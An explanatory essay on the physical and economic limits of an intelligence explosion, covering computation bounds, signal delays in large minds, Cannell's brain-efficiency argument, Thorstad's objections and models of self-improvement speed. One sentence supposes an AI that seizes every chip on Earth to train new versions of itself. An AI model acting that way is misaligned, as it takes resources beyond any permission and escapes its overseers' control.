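Lloyd's machine is almost 10³¹ times as fast as the Rubin processor, but in the same time it could exhaustively search a problem only 103 bits larger. If a designer had to choose which of 500 optional parts to include and could judge a design only by testing it, even a computer made of the whole universe could not find the best design. Real tests also take many operations each, and every thousandfold increase in operations per test shrinks the searchable problem by another ten bits.

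The figure for the cosmic horizon comes from *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026), which applies the Margolus–Levitin bound to the largest mass that the region can contain. The paper warns that such limits have moved before, by orders of magnitude in both directions. Another such shift would hardly matter for brute-force search, because ten orders of magnitude change the number of bits that can be searched exhaustively by only 33. *The Observer World* (2026), a cryptography paper, puts the universe's total at 10¹²¹ operations instead of 10¹²⁰, which adds about three bits. A quantum computer at most doubles the number of bits, since the best quantum method for blind search still needs roughly the square root of the number of tries a classical search needs.

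A superintelligence would therefore have to avoid most of the search, as human experts do. Sandberg gives two examples of such shortcuts. The fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, needs about N log N steps where the obvious method needs N². For a million data points, that is about 50,000 times fewer steps. The other is 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle for which nobody expects a method that is fast in every case. Chip designers still routinely solve large instances, because the puzzles that come up in practice have regularities that a program can exploit.

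Ord (2026) observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments, could lose a game that favoured its opponent, and might find chaotic systems impossible to predict. For example, if errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days, however fast the computer is.

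### How large one mind can be

A bigger computer can do more operations, but its parts are further apart. Light travels 300 nanometres in a femtosecond, so if a machine stored one bit per atom at the density of Lloyd's solid computer, a one-femtosecond step could use only about a billion bits, or a tenth of a gigabyte.

The human brain gives a rough standard for how quickly the parts of a mind must communicate. Its fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, so a signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres, which is close to the shortest interval between two firings of a neuron. Light is three million times as fast. A machine that used light to carry signals could be larger than a brain or think faster, but increasing its size would reduce how much faster it could think.

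| Machine | Width | Time for light to cross | Speed compared with a brain, if its parts are equally in touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large computer case | 45 cm | 1.5 nanoseconds | 1 million times faster |
| A data centre | 450 m | 1.5 microseconds | 1,000 times faster |
| A planet like the Earth | 12,700 km | 42 milliseconds | 28 times slower |
| A shell around the Sun at the Earth's distance | 300 million km | 17 minutes | 670,000 times slower |
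| The Milky Way | 100,000 light years | 100,000 years | 2×10¹⁵ times slower |

A mind spread around the Sun would need more than a week for one second of human-like thought. But each part could think quickly by itself and send its conclusions to the others, as scientists in different cities do. The whole would then resemble a civilisation more than a person, and its members could disagree or act on outdated information. Sandberg applies the economics of interstellar trade to such systems, because prices can differ between distant parts.

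How much this matters depends on the task. A billion processors can add a billion numbers in about 30 rounds, by adding pairs, then pairs of the results, and so on. But to calculate the orbits of three bodies that attract one another, a program has to calculate their positions at one moment before it can calculate them at the next. Extra processors do little to speed this up, and distant ones don't help at all.

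The same difficulty applies to energy. As Ord points out, our solar system has one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, so a mind that needed a galaxy's energy to reach some higher level of intelligence would have to wait a very long time.

### Is the brain already near the limit?

None of this would matter much if brains were already nearly as efficient as physics allows. Jacob Cannell, an engineer with experience of neuroscience, deep learning and graphics processors, argues in *Brain Efficiency* that they are. If the brain were six orders of magnitude from the practical limits on energy efficiency, hardware could keep improving for perhaps two decades after matching it, and an intelligence explosion could compress that progress into a much shorter time. If the brain is instead close to those limits, matching it will use up most of the improvement left in conventional chips.

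The calculation starts with synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. For each signal, a synapse does something like a multiplication, using a flow of charged particles. More particles give a more precise result, and 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 of them. At a tenth of an electronvolt each (an electronvolt is 1.6×10⁻¹⁹ joules), one multiplication needs about 10,000 electronvolts. The brain would need at least 0.16 watts to do 10¹⁴ of these per second, and Cannell estimates that sending signals along its wiring takes up to another watt. A real brain uses about 10 watts, roughly an order of magnitude more than the minimum for a machine of this design.

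Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential writer on the dangers of AI, claimed that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell replies that closing that gap would leave about one electronvolt for each synaptic operation. One electronvolt is enough to flip a bit reliably but much too little for a multiplication.

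Yudkowsky and Cannell disagree mostly about what a synapse does. Yudkowsky is about right if it passes on one bit, and Cannell is about right if it multiplies two 8-bit numbers with loose particles. At one electronvolt per switch, a digital circuit with 120 to 12,000 switches would need 120 to 12,000 electronvolts for the same multiplication. Cannell's figure for the synapse, 10,000 electronvolts, is near the top of that range. A good digital design might therefore use 10 to 100 times less energy than the synapse, although its wires would use up part of that saving.

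Cannell's claim that the brain is near physical limits applies only to irreversible machines made of ordinary materials. It leaves open the possibility that reversible computers, though larger, slower or harder to build, could do far better. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes the argument more broadly, as placing the brain at a fundamental physical frontier. Cannell concludes that a leap far beyond humans within hours or days is possible but unlikely.

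Even if Cannell is right about energy, machines need not stop near the human level. A brain uses 10 watts, so a data centre drawing 100 megawatts could run the equivalent of ten million brains on hardware no more efficient than a brain. Chan and colleagues reach a similar number from present chips. They estimate that once AI systems are as good at AI research as experts, at today's running costs, OpenAI's computers alone could do the work of about 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers.

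A superintelligence could also surpass people by thinking faster. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares transistors that switch billions of times per second with neurons that fire about a hundred times per second. Even if it took a thousand transistor switches in a row to do the work of one neuron firing, a machine could still think 10,000 times as fast as a person.

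Cannell accepts that chips are much faster than the brain but thinks the brain runs slowly to save energy. Power rises in proportion to speed, so a brain-like machine running 10,000 times as fast would need 100 kilowatts. Present hardware would need far more, because it stores the strengths of a network's connections in separate memory chips. Fetching 10¹⁵ bits from three centimetres away takes about 3,000 joules, so doing it 100 times per second, just to match the brain's speed, would take 300 kilowatts. Running many copies at once reduces the energy needed per copy, since one fetch can serve them all. A single very fast mind would therefore need a lot of power, but 100 kilowatts is a thousandth of what a large data centre uses, so energy doesn't rule one out.

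A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Brain efficiency* questioned Cannell's apparent assumption that self-improvement can take off only if Moore's law has room to continue. The commenter thought that once algorithms as capable as the brain's are found, better algorithms could produce an intelligence explosion on existing chips.

Cannell expects little from software either. He argues that programmers soon learn to get nearly everything out of a new games console, that no programmer could make a modern game run on an old Atari, and that evolution has already had half a billion years to improve neural networks. This argument is much less exact than the one about energy, and later progress is evidence against it. According to figures that Chan and colleagues cite, better software alone now halves the computation needed to train a model of a given ability about every 4.5 months. That is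 a sixfold gain each year, which is too fast for a field near its limit.

One of Cannell's other limits is weaker now than when he wrote. The world then had fewer than a million suitable processors, which together could perform about 10²⁶ operations per day. He estimated that training a human-level AI would take 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations, so even an AI that seized every chip on Earth might need a day to train each new version of itself. The world's AI chips could now perform about 1.3×10²⁷ operations per day, enough for 13 training runs at the top of his range.

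### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the hypothesis, which he defines as the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He grants that machines may approach human intelligence and doesn't argue that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible. But he argues that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and he gives four reasons to expect growth to slow instead.

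Good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, semiconductor researchers kept Moore's law going only by increasing their effort about 18-fold, because each unit of research achieved much less. Even so, the returns to research were high. An 18-fold increase is about four doublings of effort, and 43 years of Moore's law are more than 21 doublings of output, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of output. This agrees with a figure that Davidson and colleagues cite for operations per dollar. If AI did the research, and better chips let more AI run, such returns would be more than enough to speed up progress. They would shrink if AI automated only the human thinking and not the factories and experiments.

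For AI software, Chan and colleagues report central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 doublings of output per doubling of effort. A value above one means fully automated research would accelerate. For two of the three fields studied, however, the plausible range extends below one. The data also come from years when computing power was growing fast, which may have made software research look more productive than it was.

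Bottlenecks are Thorstad's next reason. If nine tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole becomes only ten times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for research in which humans must still do some tasks. With unlimited computing power, L human researchers who must do a share s of the tasks can achieve at most as much as

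L / s^(1/(1 − σ))

researchers working without AI. Here σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily progress on one task can make up for a lack of progress on another. If humans must do a tenth of the tasks and σ is 0.5, a thousand researchers can do the work of at most 100,000. If σ is 0.2, they can do the work of only about 18,000. At a hundredth of the tasks, the first figure rises to 10 million. Bottlenecks of this kind can stop an explosion at almost any level, far below any limit in physics, but the ceiling rises steeply as the last human tasks disappear.

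Thorstad also points to physical constraints, such as overheating, the cost of factories, and transistors that are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Developers have so far got around them by buying more chips.

Thorstad's last reason is that exponential growth in computing has produced only linear growth in ability. In chess and Go, for example, playing strength has risen by roughly equal steps on the Elo scale as computing power multiplied. He adds that if intelligence grew in proportion to transistors, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which few people would believe.

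Ord replies that Elo is a logarithmic scale. A 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, and an 800-point lead means about a hundred to one. A program that gains 400 points every few years therefore improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in its odds of winning. Nobody has shown which scale measures intelligence, so the chess example is not evidence for or against an intelligence explosion.

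Recent events have also shifted part of the burden of proof. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code by May 2026, and that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August. Chan and colleagues still judge that productivity had not risen enough for progress to accelerate by itself.

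### What could stop an explosion early

Ord lists several reasons an intelligence explosion might stop before it reaches the limits of physics. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of the best possible computer, and the best neural network far short of the best possible program. Training data may lack things people never write down. Growth could also stall because of a flaw in the system that started it.

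Power limits any AI that has to improve itself inside one building. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) models this by using the facility's usable power to cap how many bits it can erase per second. Chips that erase a bit at every switch can improve on Rubin by a factor of at most about 14,000, so any further gain inside the same building would have to come from software or reversible hardware.

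Time may be the tightest constraint. Each round of self-improvement requires training and testing a new system, and training a leading model can now take three months or more. Ord thinks it very unlikely that this time can shrink towards zero. In that case, growth would speed up as machines took over the research, settle at some fast but steady rate, and flatten out near the ceiling.

In Chan and colleagues' simplest model, software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. Taken literally, the model reaches Forethought's 13 orders of magnitude in about 19 months, and the last doubling takes around two minutes. If every doubling took at least a month, the same progress would take more than four years. With a minimum of three months, it would take about eleven years.
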